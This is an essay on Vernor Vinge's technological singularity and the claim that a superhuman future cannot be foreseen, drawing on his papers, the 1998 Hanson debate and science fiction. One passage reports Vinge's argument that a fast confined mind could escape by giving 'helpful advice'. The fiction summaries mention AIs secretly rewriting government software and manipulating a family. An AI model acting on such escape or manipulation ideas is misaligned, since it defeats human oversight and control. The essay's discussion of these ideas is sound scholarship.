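# The technological singularity as an event horizon beyond which prediction fails

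## What Vernor Vinge claimed in 1983 and 1993

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, used "the technological singularity" to mean the creation of minds that exceed our own, together with the break in history that follows. He published the idea in 1983 and set it out at length in 1993, and both times he combined two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that technology will soon produce superhuman intelligence, meaning a mind (a machine, a group or an enhanced person) that clearly exceeds the ablest humans in general intellectual ability. The second is that we will not be able to understand the world once such minds exist, so we cannot now predict what it will be like.

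Several of Vinge's best-informed critics have accepted the forecast but rejected the claim about its limits. But the word "singularity" refers to those limits. In mathematics and physics, a singularity is a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. General relativity fails in this way at the centre of a black hole. Vinge never meant that progress, or anything else, would become infinite.

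### The 1983 column

Vinge recalled in a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus* that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He argued there that if we ever got a human-equivalent intelligence, things would very soon be different, and that the result would be in some sense unknowable because the creative impetus would no longer come from us. The panel led to a column of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a magazine of science and science fiction. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* reprints both his recollection and the column's key passage.

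In the column, Vinge predicted that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own. He wrote that history would then reach a transition as "impenetrable" as the centre of a black hole, and that "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". He thought the prospect already troubled science-fiction writers, who could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future.

In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge called the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, Danaylov (2012) reproduced the page and identified it as the first use of the term in its current technological sense. The dictionary has no earlier citation, though its editors still ask readers for one.

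### The steps of the 1993 paper

In the column's key passage, Vinge asserts his claim without arguing for it. He gave the argument ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented at VISION-21, a symposium held on 30 and 31 March 1993 and sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In the abstract, he predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after.

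He began with the ways in which it might happen, and counted four:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that we could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

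Vinge had another reason for confidence, which was that there were several routes. All except the biological one depend largely on better computer hardware, which had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. He based his estimate largely on that curve, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge knew that the hardware curve supported less than his date might suggest. He expected the software to be difficult, with many false starts, so that self-aware machines would appear only after hardware had grown substantially more powerful than the human brain. Hardware is therefore more a precondition in his argument than a cause. He also described how the singularity might not happen. Perhaps the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose were right to deny that machines could have minds, or perhaps single neurons compute far more than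 most people assumed. In that case hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the complexity of their own design work. People would have some very powerful machines and would probably remember the period as a golden age, but progress would end.

Vinge argued that superhuman minds would speed up progress. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tries out solutions in the world itself. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such simulations much faster still would, in Vinge's view, carry us into a regime as different from the human past as we are from the lower animals. They could also design more intelligent minds, on a still shorter time scale, which would speed up progress further. Developments that people had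 expected in a million years, if ever, might come within the next century.

Vinge called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". To conclude that prediction would fail, he needed to assume that the minds behind the change would differ from ours in ways that our models cannot capture, because even very fast change can be predictable. A charge of dynamite explodes in a fraction of a second, but a quarry engineer can still say beforehand roughly how much rock it will shift. When Vinge asked what the world would look like a month or two after the event, or a day or two, he conceded that he had "only analogies to point to", and offered the rise of humankind as one.

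The rest of the paper discusses how people might respond. Vinge thought competition would make the Singularity unavoidable if it is possible at all. He recommended more attention to what he called intelligence amplification (IA), which means raising human ability through tools, networks and interfaces instead of building a separate artificial mind. He had hoped IA would be clearly safer, but reported with some regret that he could not show that it was.

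### Weak and strong superhumanity

Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of nanotechnology, had suggested that people could confine superhuman machines with physical barriers or built-in rules and safely examine their results. Vinge disagreed. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a prisoner does a year's thinking in about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge argued that over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

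The prisoner in this story is an ordinary human mind running very fast, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity is a mind better in kind than a human one, whatever its speed. To illustrate the difference, Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would produce any human insight. He plainly expected the answer to be no, but allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

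The distinction matters for prediction because a fast human mind would still want and reason more or less as people do. What we know about people would remain some guide to it, even if events came too quickly for anyone to follow. We would have no such guide to a strongly superhuman mind. Vinge complained that most speculation assumed weak superhumanity, and said that our best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind. He could not say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, but he suggested that such minds would communicate at bandwidths far higher than speech or writing, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and have self-awareness that grows or shrinks to fit the problem at hand.

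Vinge's dog example shows that dog and human minds differ in kind, and that a dog would not close the gap by thinking faster. It does not show whether a similar gap separates human minds from any greater intelligence.

### Von Neumann, Good and what Vinge added

Vinge cited two predecessors. In his 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how ever-accelerating technology seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass every human intellectual activity could also design better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

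Vinge said in the *Locus* interview that he and von Neumann both expected a future that people could not know. Von Neumann seemed to be thinking of very advanced but ordinary technical progress, while Vinge thought the fundamental reason was that technology would create something smarter than a human. Without superhuman intelligence, he wrote in 1993, we would get only a glut of technical riches that nobody ever properly absorbed.

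Good had already described a machine smarter than people and the runaway improvement that would follow. He called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Vinge also considered more ways that superhuman intelligence could arise. Good's argument concerns machines, while three of the four routes in Vinge's 1993 paper involve people or their networks.

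### The 1998 discussion and the two opacity claims

By the late 1990s, people interested in the future were constantly arguing about the Singularity, but the economist Robin Hanson thought they rarely stayed on one point long enough to examine it. He tried to remedy this with *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, for which he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, including Hanson, and Vinge replied to the comments. Anyone could then join a debate from 6 to 20 September 1998 on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group that wanted to overcome human limits through technology.

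The thirteen contributors were sympathetic to Vinge, which makes their criticisms especially useful. They included the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin and a number of writers already committed to thinking about superhuman futures. Good, Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were also on Hanson's list but sent nothing. Vinge remarked in his replies that in most of his conversations, people doubted that anyone could build a machine with a human-equivalent mind. These contributors most often criticized his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) later reprinted eight of the contributions as a book chapter.

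The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people used "the singularity" for at least three different things: verticality, or extremely fast change; superintelligence, or the arrival of minds more intelligent than ours; and unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but it was unclear whether he meant all three as part of the definition. If superintelligence came and change was very fast, but people had foreseen the outcome reasonably well, Bostrom asked, would Vinge have been wrong about the singularity, or would there have been no singularity? Vinge replied only in part, saying that he regarded verticality as a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. This report is about unpredictability, and it discusses speed and superintelligence as premises of that claim.

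Vinge made a stronger and a weaker claim about unpredictability at different times. The *strong opacity claim* is that nothing useful can be known now about the world after superhuman intelligence. His 1983 wording suggests this claim, as does an interview, quoted by the physicist Michael Nielsen in his comment, in which Vinge called things beyond that point "completely unknowable". The *weak opacity claim* is that progress after superhuman intelligence will be qualitatively less understandable than past progress. In 1998, Vinge restated his position as two points, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible eventuality if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

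A single useful and well-founded prediction about the later world would refute the strong claim, whereas the weak claim holds, however many predictions succeed, as long as that world is harder to understand than earlier ones were. Vinge told Hanson that he still found the "mild form" of his claim very credible. He said his intuition also still favoured the strong version, although over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a level-headed view of superhumanity like Hanson's increasingly plausible.

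Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, a message to the list dated 16 September, also admitted that he liked to speculate about the later world, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so. For planning, he sorted the possibilities into no Singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. A takeoff is the passage from human-level to far superhuman intelligence, which takes hours to months if it is hard and years to decades if it is soft. In his reply, one of fifteen selected posts from the debate included in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans. This understates Vinge's restatement, because "less understandable" describes the kind of change as well as its size. But Hanson was right that the restatement commits Vinge to far less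 than the black hole comparison did.

### How "event horizon" became the label

An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole that light cannot escape from within, so an outside observer cannot see what happens beyond it. In 1983, Vinge compared the singularity to the centre of a black hole. In his 1993 paper, he wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel an "opaque wall across the future", and he did not use the phrase "event horizon".

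In September 1997, in a mailing-list thread called *Black Goo*, Dan Clemmensen defined the Singularity "as Vinge does", as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom (1997) objected that this definition makes the Singularity relative to the observer. If he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, he argued, no singularity would occur for him, however explosive the growth in computing power. An ordinary horizon also shifts with the observer. In the 1998 discussion, the researcher Alexander Chislenko proposed "Concept Horizon" as a better term than Singularity, partly because it implies an observer. Anders Sandberg, another participant, had sorted the meanings of the word and called one of them the "wall" or "prediction horizon". Vinge agreed that this was part of what he had wanted to convey.

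The use of "event horizon" to name a position seems to go back to Yudkowsky (2007). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who had also taken part in 1998, complained that people were combining three separate schools of thought. The Accelerating Change school, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technology feeds on itself and, in its strong form, that smooth curves can be used to predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive. The Intelligence Explosion school follows Good. Yudkowsky listed only Vinge as an advocate of the Event Horizon school, and added that its view was the original meaning of "Singularity".

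Yudkowsky gave each school a core claim and a strong claim. The Event Horizon core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and that the resulting future will be far weirder than most science fiction, different in kind and not just in its gadgets. The strong claim is that the future after superhuman intelligence is "absolutely unpredictable". Its argument is that nobody can work out what such an intelligence will do without being at least its equal, just as nobody can predict where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, will move without playing at its level. This is the strong opacity claim with a supporting argument. The core claim is closer to the weak opacity claim, but matches it only loosely, because a very weird world can still be partly foreseeable.

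Yudkowsky observed that the core claims of the three schools support one another, while their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending the curve of computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts the claim that the world after that arrival can't be predicted. Vinge used a hardware curve without this contradiction, because he extended it only as far as the arrival itself.

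*FAI FAQ draft*, written for a planned set of answers about friendly AI, adopted Yudkowsky's three meanings. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, also uses this classification and lists Vinge's view under "Event horizon thesis".

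## Science fiction and the problem of writing characters smarter than their author

Vinge ran into the limits of prediction while writing stories, some twenty years before he called them a singularity. He wanted to write about the first person with an enhanced mind and found that he could not. By his own account, this failure led to his claim that history will reach a point beyond which prediction fails.

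### "Bookworm, Run!" and Campbell's refusal

In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), Vinge recalls planning a story in 1962, his last year of high school, about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. The plot included earlier experiments on chimpanzees, and his younger sister told him that it sounded pretty dull except for the chimpanzee. He decided to write the chimpanzee's story first and save the important one, with the human hero, for later. John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, bought the chimpanzee story and published it in March 1966 as "Bookworm, Run!"

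Its hero, Norman Simmons, is a chimpanzee whose brain is linked to an advanced computer. That computer has accidentally stayed connected to another that holds all the US government's files, and within six weeks Norman has absorbed them. He escapes from a post its commander calls the most secure in America, and correctly guesses that a Soviet spy ring is at work nearby. Vinge could write Norman because Norman is superhuman in only a few respects. He has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old, he would rather read science fiction than study, and facts often flood his mind so fast that he cannot pick out the ones he needs. When he strays too far from his computer, his mind breaks down and soldiers recapture him.

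The commander, General Pederson, then argues that nobody should ever try the technique on a human. If they chose the wrong person, he says, they could defeat that person only by luck, because "we can't outthink that which, by definition, is smarter than we". But he learns that the Soviets have wired a dog to a computer, and that one of their leaders plans to use the technique on himself. Pederson realizes that he will have to do so first. The story ends there, with the world about to become "unimaginably different".

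Vinge never wrote the story about the enhanced human. He once tried something similar, and Campbell's rejection letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or else show them as children, as Wilmar Shiras did in *Children of the Atom*, or in disguise, as Campbell did in "The Idealists". He added that writers could wait until the superman was senile, as an episode of the television comedy *Quark* had done.

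Campbell was writing about fiction, but Vinge applied the point to history. He wrote that he had tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He argued that every writer who considers minds greater than our own faces the same problem, then turned to the singularity in words that closely follow his 1983 column. He added that Mark Twain could predict television, but no dog ever could. Vinge told this story about forty years after the event, so he may have made the connection between the letter and his theory seem more direct than it was. He also acknowledged that his thinking in the 1960s owed much to ideas that Good and others had circulated.

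### How Vinge kept superhuman minds out of view

The problem grew worse for Vinge as he came to expect superhuman intelligence soon. He liked to write hard science fiction, which keeps close to known science, and stories on the scale of Olaf Stapledon's novels, which span millions of years or more. In an interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke (2003) for *Strange Horizons*, he said these two tastes conflicted, because interstellar and even interplanetary empires now seemed likely to come after the human era, and "the present-day audience and I are not post-human". The author cannot work out what a post-human would think, and even if he could, readers might not follow it or care.

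Vinge's *True Names* (1981) shows the reader what the Mailman, the story's threat, has done, but never what he thinks. Other hackers know him only through text, and because he takes a day or two over every reply, they assume for a long time that he is a clown with cheap equipment. Government investigators then discover, mostly by luck, that someone has been rewriting the software that allocates federal resources. They can detect the changes only because a few older departments in the Federal Screw Standards Commission still keep their main records on paper. About thirty percent of those departments' decision programs show tampering, which would have taken a large team of technicians and lawyers months.

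The Mailman is a program left over from a government project, and it replies slowly because it cannot pass for a person at the speed of conversation. In his 1993 paper, Vinge cited the novella as an example of a human-equivalent mind on weak hardware, "literally slow". So the character who seems most superhuman is closer to an ordinary mind given extra time. Vinge goes further near the end, when two hackers take over much of the world's computing power and he describes their enlarged minds from the inside. But he mostly describes what they can perceive and control, and he soon has them give up that power.

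*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) skips the Singularity itself. Its characters have travelled forward inside stasis fields, in which no time passes, and emerge on an Earth that the rest of humanity has left. As they try to solve a murder, they also argue about where everyone went. Vinge implies that humanity passed through the Singularity while they were in stasis, but no witness survives to confirm it.

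In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge changed the laws of physics. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, he divided the galaxy into four concentric zones. No intelligence can exist in the Unthinking Depths at the core. In the surrounding Slow Zone, which contains Earth, artificial minds stay limited and nothing travels faster than light. In the Beyond, ships can outrun light and machines can be superhuman. The outermost zone, the Transcend, is home to godlike minds called Powers. One Power wakes after five billion years and begins to absorb whole civilisations, but the zones leave places where people of ordinary ability can still act. Vinge told Blaschke that the zones gave him "a very tunable restriction on progress". Kirkus Reviews reported that he had invented them by learning to "turn extrapolations sideways". He placed further from the galaxy's centre what another novelist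 would have placed in the distant future. The prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), takes place wholly inside the Slow Zone, so Vinge had no superhuman minds to keep out of view.

### The devices that other writers use

Other novelists have found similar ways around the problem, and the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Singularity* (2023) collects many of them. Some let an author avoid saying anything about a superhuman world, while others require the author to say quite a lot.

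The simplest way around the problem is to set the story before the Singularity or long after it. David Marusek's *Counting Heads* (2005) opens a sequence in which people feel the Singularity approaching but never reach it. Charles Stross set *Singularity Sky* (2003) long afterwards, when an artificial mind called the Eschaton has scattered much of humanity among the stars and mostly leaves people alone unless they try to tamper with the past. Stross can therefore write about spies, revolutionaries and naval officers. An author can also reverse technological progress. In the 1983 column, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes, Vinge advised anyone setting a story more than a century ahead to put a nuclear war in between, so that the world would stay intelligible.

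Frank Herbert kept thinking machines out of *Dune* (1965) with a law, whereas Vinge later used physics for the same purpose in his fiction. The people of *Dune* rose against the machines long before the story opens, and they still forbid anyone to build one. The ban works well in a novel, but Vinge argued in 1993 that a real law of this kind would only ensure that somebody else got the machines first.

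Many authors describe the event through people it has passed by. In Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), every animal and human on Earth suddenly becomes far more intelligent. Anderson follows, among others, Archie Brock, a farmhand who had a mental disability before the change and now has a mind that readers can understand. In Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1983, expanded into a novel in 1985), a researcher's engineered cells become intelligent and begin to remake the people who carry them. Bear shows much of the transformation through a few people who are immune to it. Both authors can describe the streets, the empty houses and the fear without saying what the new minds are thinking.

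Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) takes this method furthest. Its main characters copy their minds into computers and return from the dead, yet they remain recognisably human and watch their successors from outside. The successors take the planets apart to build a Matrioshka brain, a set of nested shells of computers that surround the sun and run on its energy. They also run an economy in which no one can take part and stay human. Stross writes hardly any of their conversation, but he says a good deal about what they need and what they do to the solar system. The family's robot cat, which turns out to have been manipulating them, is a superhuman mind in disguise, as in Campbell's story.

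Some authors show only what superhuman minds leave behind. *Five Cautionary SF Tales About Enhanced Intelligence* (2023) describes a novel by George Turner about an experiment that produced three kinds of genius. One kind excelled at science and another at art, but ordinary people could not usefully assess what the third had achieved. The members of this third group killed themselves before the story begins, for reasons nobody understands, and the hero has to investigate their hidden legacy. This lets Turner claim that they were beyond us without having to demonstrate it.

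In Stanislaw Lem's *Golem XIV*, published in parts between 1973 and 1981, a superhuman military computer loses interest in strategy and lectures human scientists about evolution, humanity and itself. Golem tells its listeners that it has to reduce itself to their level, so Lem only had to write a very clever lecturer, and readers have to take the greater mind behind the lectures on trust. Baffled human editors supply a foreword and an afterword, and Golem eventually stops speaking to people.

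### Greg Egan's dissent

Greg Egan, an Australian novelist with a degree in mathematics, writes about posthumans from their own point of view. Much of the civilisation in his *Diaspora* (1997) has lived as conscious software for nine hundred years, and the main characters consider this normal. In the *Aurealis interview* (2009), he told the philosopher Russell Blackford that he asks what such characters would worry about. People in his earlier *Permutation City* have existential crises because they have woken up as software. By the time of *Diaspora*, copying and editing oneself is routine, and people worry about physics problems that might help them escape a cosmic disaster.

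Egan also told Blackford that humans have crossed a threshold that puts them, in a certain sense, on an equal footing with any being capable of abstract reasoning. He compared this to Turing completeness. Once a computer can perform a few basic operations, people can program it to do any calculation that any other computer can do. With the patience to swap floppy disks all day, Egan could have used his 1988 Amiga to do anything his 2008 iMac could do except respond to outside events in real time. He suspected that something similar holds for minds. Aliens a billion years older than us might think faster or know more facts, but they would use the same general-purpose tools, and with patience and "a very large notebook" we could understand whatever they told us.

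In Vinge's terms, Egan accepts weak superhumanity but denies that strong superhumanity would involve any idea that humans could never understand. He told another interviewer, David Conyers, that he also dislikes the word "transhuman" because it suggests beings who have become alien and incomprehensible. He prefers to stress that people in every era have wanted much the same things, such as less violence, poverty and disease.

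When Blackford posted the passage on his blog under the title *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), several readers doubted the step from computers to minds. One pointed out that earthworms have neurons too, so the same reasoning would imply that a worm could in theory understand us. Egan can answer that his threshold is abstract reasoning, which worms have not reached. Another reader, Harald Striepe, argued that understanding something complicated may require holding many parts of it in mind at once. This objection is harder to answer, because a notebook can store all the parts but somebody still has to see how they fit together.

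A third reader compared two chess programs, Rybka and Chessmaster. On the same hardware, Rybka played about 400 rating points better, which under the usual formula means it could expect to win about ten of every eleven game points. Turing completeness guarantees that a slow machine can run the better program if someone supplies it, but the weaker program may still be unable to work out what the better one is doing. A clerk could carry out every step of a calculation by hand in the same way, without knowing what it was for.

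Even if Egan is right, his claim concerns what people could understand with unlimited time and a willing teacher. His aliens explain thoughts they have already had, but a person trying to predict what superhuman minds will do has no such explanation. Egan also made an exception for responding in real time, which people would need to do to keep up with a fast-changing world.

### From an unwritable character to an unforeseeable world

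Vinge never spelled out the argument that connects the limits of fiction to the limits of prediction. An author has to supply a character's thoughts, and nobody can supply a thought that is beyond them, so nobody can write a mind greater than their own. Such minds will run the world after the Singularity, and therefore nobody can foresee that world.

Authors can write characters somewhat cleverer than themselves. They can spend a month on an answer that the character gives in a second, and they can look up whatever the character is supposed to know. They also know how the story ends. In "Bookworm, Run!", for example, Norman has a perfect memory of technical specifications that Vinge composed at leisure. Norman's brilliant guess about the spy ring comes "without any specific reason", and it is right because Vinge put the spies there.

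With these tricks, an author can imitate speed, knowledge and foresight, and so come fairly close to portraying weak superhumanity, but cannot produce an idea that no human has ever had. A novelist can say that a character has proved a famous conjecture, but cannot print the proof unless some mathematician has found one. If strong superhumanity is possible, Campbell was probably right that nobody can write it convincingly from the inside.

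Even if authors cannot write characters smarter than themselves, people may still be able to foresee some things about a world with such minds in it. A forecast may need only constraints and probabilities, not the particular thoughts and dialogue that a novel needs. A writer who wants to show the chess engine Rybka playing in a story has to find real moves for it, but someone betting on a match between Rybka and Chessmaster can do very well with the ratings alone. Stross did something similar in *Accelerando*. He could not say what his posthumans talk about, but he could reason that they would want to compute, that computing takes matter and energy, and that most of both in our solar system is in the planets and the sun. He may be wrong about any of this, but we would check it against physics and economics, not by whether his characters were convincing.

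Novelists also leave out some possible futures because readers could not relate to them. Egan admitted to Blackford that people's experience in the future might be something "we'd struggle to relate to at all", and added that there was not much point in writing a novel on that premise. A forecaster, unlike a novelist, does not have to make anyone care about the people described. Vinge said in a 2008 interview with *Locus* that near-future novels are much harder to write than far-future ones, partly because real events overtake them. The near future is easier to predict, but readers will be able to catch the novelist's mistakes.

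A persuasive novel does not show that its author has foreseen anything. Egan told Blackford that even scrupulous science-fiction writers choose the technology that lets them tell the story they want. One of his examples was an AI that rewrites itself until it is effectively omnipotent. This does not obviously violate the laws of physics or logic, and he thought it had made for very enjoyable fiction by writers like Vinge. But he thought people were "waving their hands at close to the speed of light" if they considered it overwhelmingly likely to happen.

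Vinge's argument still holds where events depend on a particular idea. Predicting what superhuman minds will invent, or what they will decide to do about us, requires some of the thoughts that the novelist could not supply. Constraints and probabilities may narrow the answers, but they could easily leave open what people most want to know. This gives some support to the weak opacity claim. The strong claim would require every useful fact about the later world to depend on such thoughts, and a novelist's trouble with a character gives no reason to believe that.

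## The case that a superhuman future cannot be foreseen

The opacity claims have better arguments behind them than a novelist's trouble with a clever character, which is weak evidence about the future. Vinge made three of these arguments in the 1990s. He thought superhuman minds would be too fast for us to follow, too different in kind for us to understand, and not separate persons of the sort our social and moral ideas assume. A fourth argument comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that nobody can predict today what people will discover only tomorrow. These arguments would rule out different kinds of prediction. For instance, we may be able to guess a mind's motives even if we cannot guess its inventions.

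### The argument from speed

Vinge's comparison of natural selection with human thought, which he used to show that progress would accelerate, also works as an argument about prediction:

1. Humans outran natural selection because they could try out solutions in their heads.
2. Because of this, the earlier pace of evolution was no guide to human history.
3. Technology will produce minds that run such simulations much faster than people can.
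4. So human history will be no guide to what those minds do.

Evolution took millions of years to turn a forelimb into a wing. The Wright brothers went from their first experimental kite to a powered aeroplane in about four years. An observer who knew only how quickly animals change would have had no reason to expect such speed.

In the 1998 debate with colleagues, Hal Finney added that machine simulations would be larger and more detailed than any a person can hold in mind. He suggested that if computers had problem-solving methods as good as ours, and their total power grew to millions and then billions of times humanity's, the ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor. New ideas would come out of laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. He foresaw a "social shear", in which some people push ahead, some hang back and others try to hold society together.

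Yudkowsky offered some arithmetic to show how quickly feedback could work. Suppose that researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and that the researchers are then themselves computers of human ability. The next doubling takes them another two years of their own time, but they now run twice as fast, so only one calendar year passes. The doubling after that takes six months, and the total time is

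2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

On these assumptions, computing speed would pass every finite limit within four years. Yudkowsky told the list that he meant this to illustrate positive feedback, and that nothing justified assuming the doublings would continue forever. Hanson doubted that doubling times would shrink in this way at all.

Yudkowsky also asked the sceptics whether they would accept that the world would be unknowable to us in a million or a billion years. Anyone who says yes has granted that technology can lead to an unknowable world, and disagrees only about when. Minds that ran a million times faster than ours, the ratio in Vinge's story of the prisoner, would do a million years of thinking in one of our years. Vinge thought a mind that was merely fast would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, so progress on this scale would take many minds in succession,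 or minds that could grow.

If the argument from speed succeeds, we cannot predict when things will happen or in what order, and before long we cannot predict particular inventions either. It gives us much less reason to think we cannot predict motives. Vinge wrote to the list that people whose brains had been copied into faster computers would not "become much greater within themselves", and such people would presumably still want company, status and safety. Speed would make the distant future arrive sooner, but that future would be no harder to predict than the distant future has always been. The argument therefore gives some support to the weak opacity claim, since nobody could follow events as they happened, but none to the strong claim.

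### The argument from kind

Vinge made his "completely unknowable" remark to Kevin Kelly, in a 1995 interview for *Wired* that the Elon/Pew Predictions Database preserves. He said there that the closest analogy was the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom. In September 1998, he wrote that the change would very likely be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and added "or a goldfish" with a smiley. The argument behind these comparisons runs as follows:

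1. What a mind can understand depends on its structure, as well as on its speed and what it has learned.
2. A goldfish or a chimpanzee has a mind that could never understand most of what drives human affairs, however long it had.
3. Strongly superhuman minds are possible, and would stand to us roughly as we stand to those animals.
4. Such minds would determine the main course of events.
5. So we could not understand the main course of events, and cannot foresee it now.

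The chimpanzee is the better example because it can learn a lot about individual people. A chimpanzee of 100,000 years ago might have known humans as rather weak apes that carried sticks and were best avoided. But its descendants' fate depended on whether people cleared their forest for farmland, tested vaccines on them or protected them in reserves. No chimpanzee could have foreseen this, because farming, medicine and conservation rest on ideas that chimpanzees cannot have.

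Vinge used this difference to explain why he preferred "singularity" to "horizon". He associated "horizon" with earlier technical changes, which people could absorb because human minds are flexible. A medieval farmer brought to a modern city would be bewildered, but he could learn to use a telephone and his children could become engineers, whereas a chimpanzee could not catch up by studying. Vinge expected the coming change to leave people, at least those who had not been augmented, in the chimpanzee's position.

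In a December 1996 message, Yudkowsky defined smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it can find obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. By this definition, even if Egan is right about what people could comprehend, they could still be far worse than a superhuman mind at inventing things.

Finney gave the best reason to think that the argument supports only the weak claim. He pointed out that insects predict people quite well, given how little detail they attempt. Butterflies flee from humans as they do from other large animals, and sometimes the human is trying to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have long flourished alongside people. He argued that we may therefore correctly predict some of what superhuman minds do, even if we are like ants to them.

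His examples also show that this might be little comfort. Lice behave as if human heads will always be warm and hairy. That has nearly always been true, but nothing in thousands of years could have warned them of insecticidal shampoo. An animal can be right about everything it is able to notice in people and still fail to foresee something they do that will kill it.

The argument from kind covers far more than the argument from speed, because it would make motives unpredictable, along with inventions and any social arrangements that depend on thoughts we cannot have. In his replies to the 1998 commentators, Vinge recalled once suggesting that after the Singularity, any goal that humans can state and whose success they can objectively measure might be attainable. The question would then be what to do next. He accepted Nielsen's examples of clearly stated goals that nobody can attain, but the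 question remains a good one. Minds that had achieved most of the goals we can describe would have to find others, which we may be unable to describe.

The strong opacity claim needs a further premise, that nothing a weaker mind can understand about a stronger one is useful to the weaker mind, and Finney's insect example suggests otherwise. The third premise is also uncertain, because it rests on an analogy. Vinge admitted to Hanson that he had no "killer argument" that human-level minds could not understand higher ones, and chess gives some evidence of how much of a stronger player's thinking a weaker player can follow.

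### The argument from changed selves

Vinge wrote in 1993 that what troubled him about the Singularity was not simply that humankind would leave centre stage. It also contradicted "some of our most deeply held notions of being". He meant above all the notion of a self, and his argument goes roughly like this:

1. Our ideas of a person, an interest, and good and evil suit minds that stay separate, change little and exchange information slowly.
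2. Strongly superhuman minds would copy and merge parts of themselves, and would grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand.
3. Among such minds, there would often be no clear answer to how many there were, or to which later mind was the same as which earlier one.
4. Forecasts about society depend on such answers, because they concern who owns, competes, votes or dies.
5. So we cannot forecast the social and moral life of such minds.

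Suppose a mind makes a thousand copies of itself the night before an election, and they merge again the next evening. It is hard to say whether it should have had one vote or a thousand. If one copy borrows money and then merges with a stranger, it is equally hard to say who owes the debt. Economists usually model a market as a certain number of buyers and sellers with fairly stable preferences. If both the number and the preferences could change within a minute, economists would have to decide what to count before they could model the market.

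Some people argued that anyone augmented along the way would see only a receding horizon. This assumes that the augmented person remains the same person. Vinge's answer drew partly on the distributed computing of the 1990s. He imagined scaling up such systems until some of their processes had human power or more, and saw "weird things being done to the notion of persistent identity". He compared the change to a four-celled embryo growing into a child. One could call the child an enhanced embryo, but it would be strange to say that the embryo had moved on to better things.

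Vinge thought that living forever would raise the same difficulty for a single person. A mind that stayed at the same capacity would, after a few thousand years, look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". To go on living, it would have to grow, and eventually it might feel little kinship with the person it had once been. He concluded that even a kind and well-managed Singularity would bring an era "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil".

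If Vinge was right, we cannot predict the social forms of such a world, or say who in it has interests and whether things are going well for them. But his argument does not rule out predicting the machines these minds would build or the energy they would use. It does not completely rule out predicting their social life either, because Vinge went on to describe it. In a 1996 essay for a British science-fiction convention, he compared the later world to bacteria, which exchange genes so freely that even the losers in their competition contribute to later solutions. He also compared it to business corporations, which can grow, shrink and fail while most of their knowledge survives. He imagined a network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. Very large minds would form to work on a hard problem and then break up into smaller ones, perhaps only human in size.

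When Vinge attached the essay to his 1998 replies, he called it one "possible flavor of unknowability" and marked the phrase with a "sic" and a smiley. He also thought some notions of ethics would still apply, possibly including a rule he attributed to Good, that we should treat our inferiors as we would want our superiors to treat us. These remarks fit the weak opacity claim, since Vinge had some idea of how such a world might work but could not say what living there would be like.

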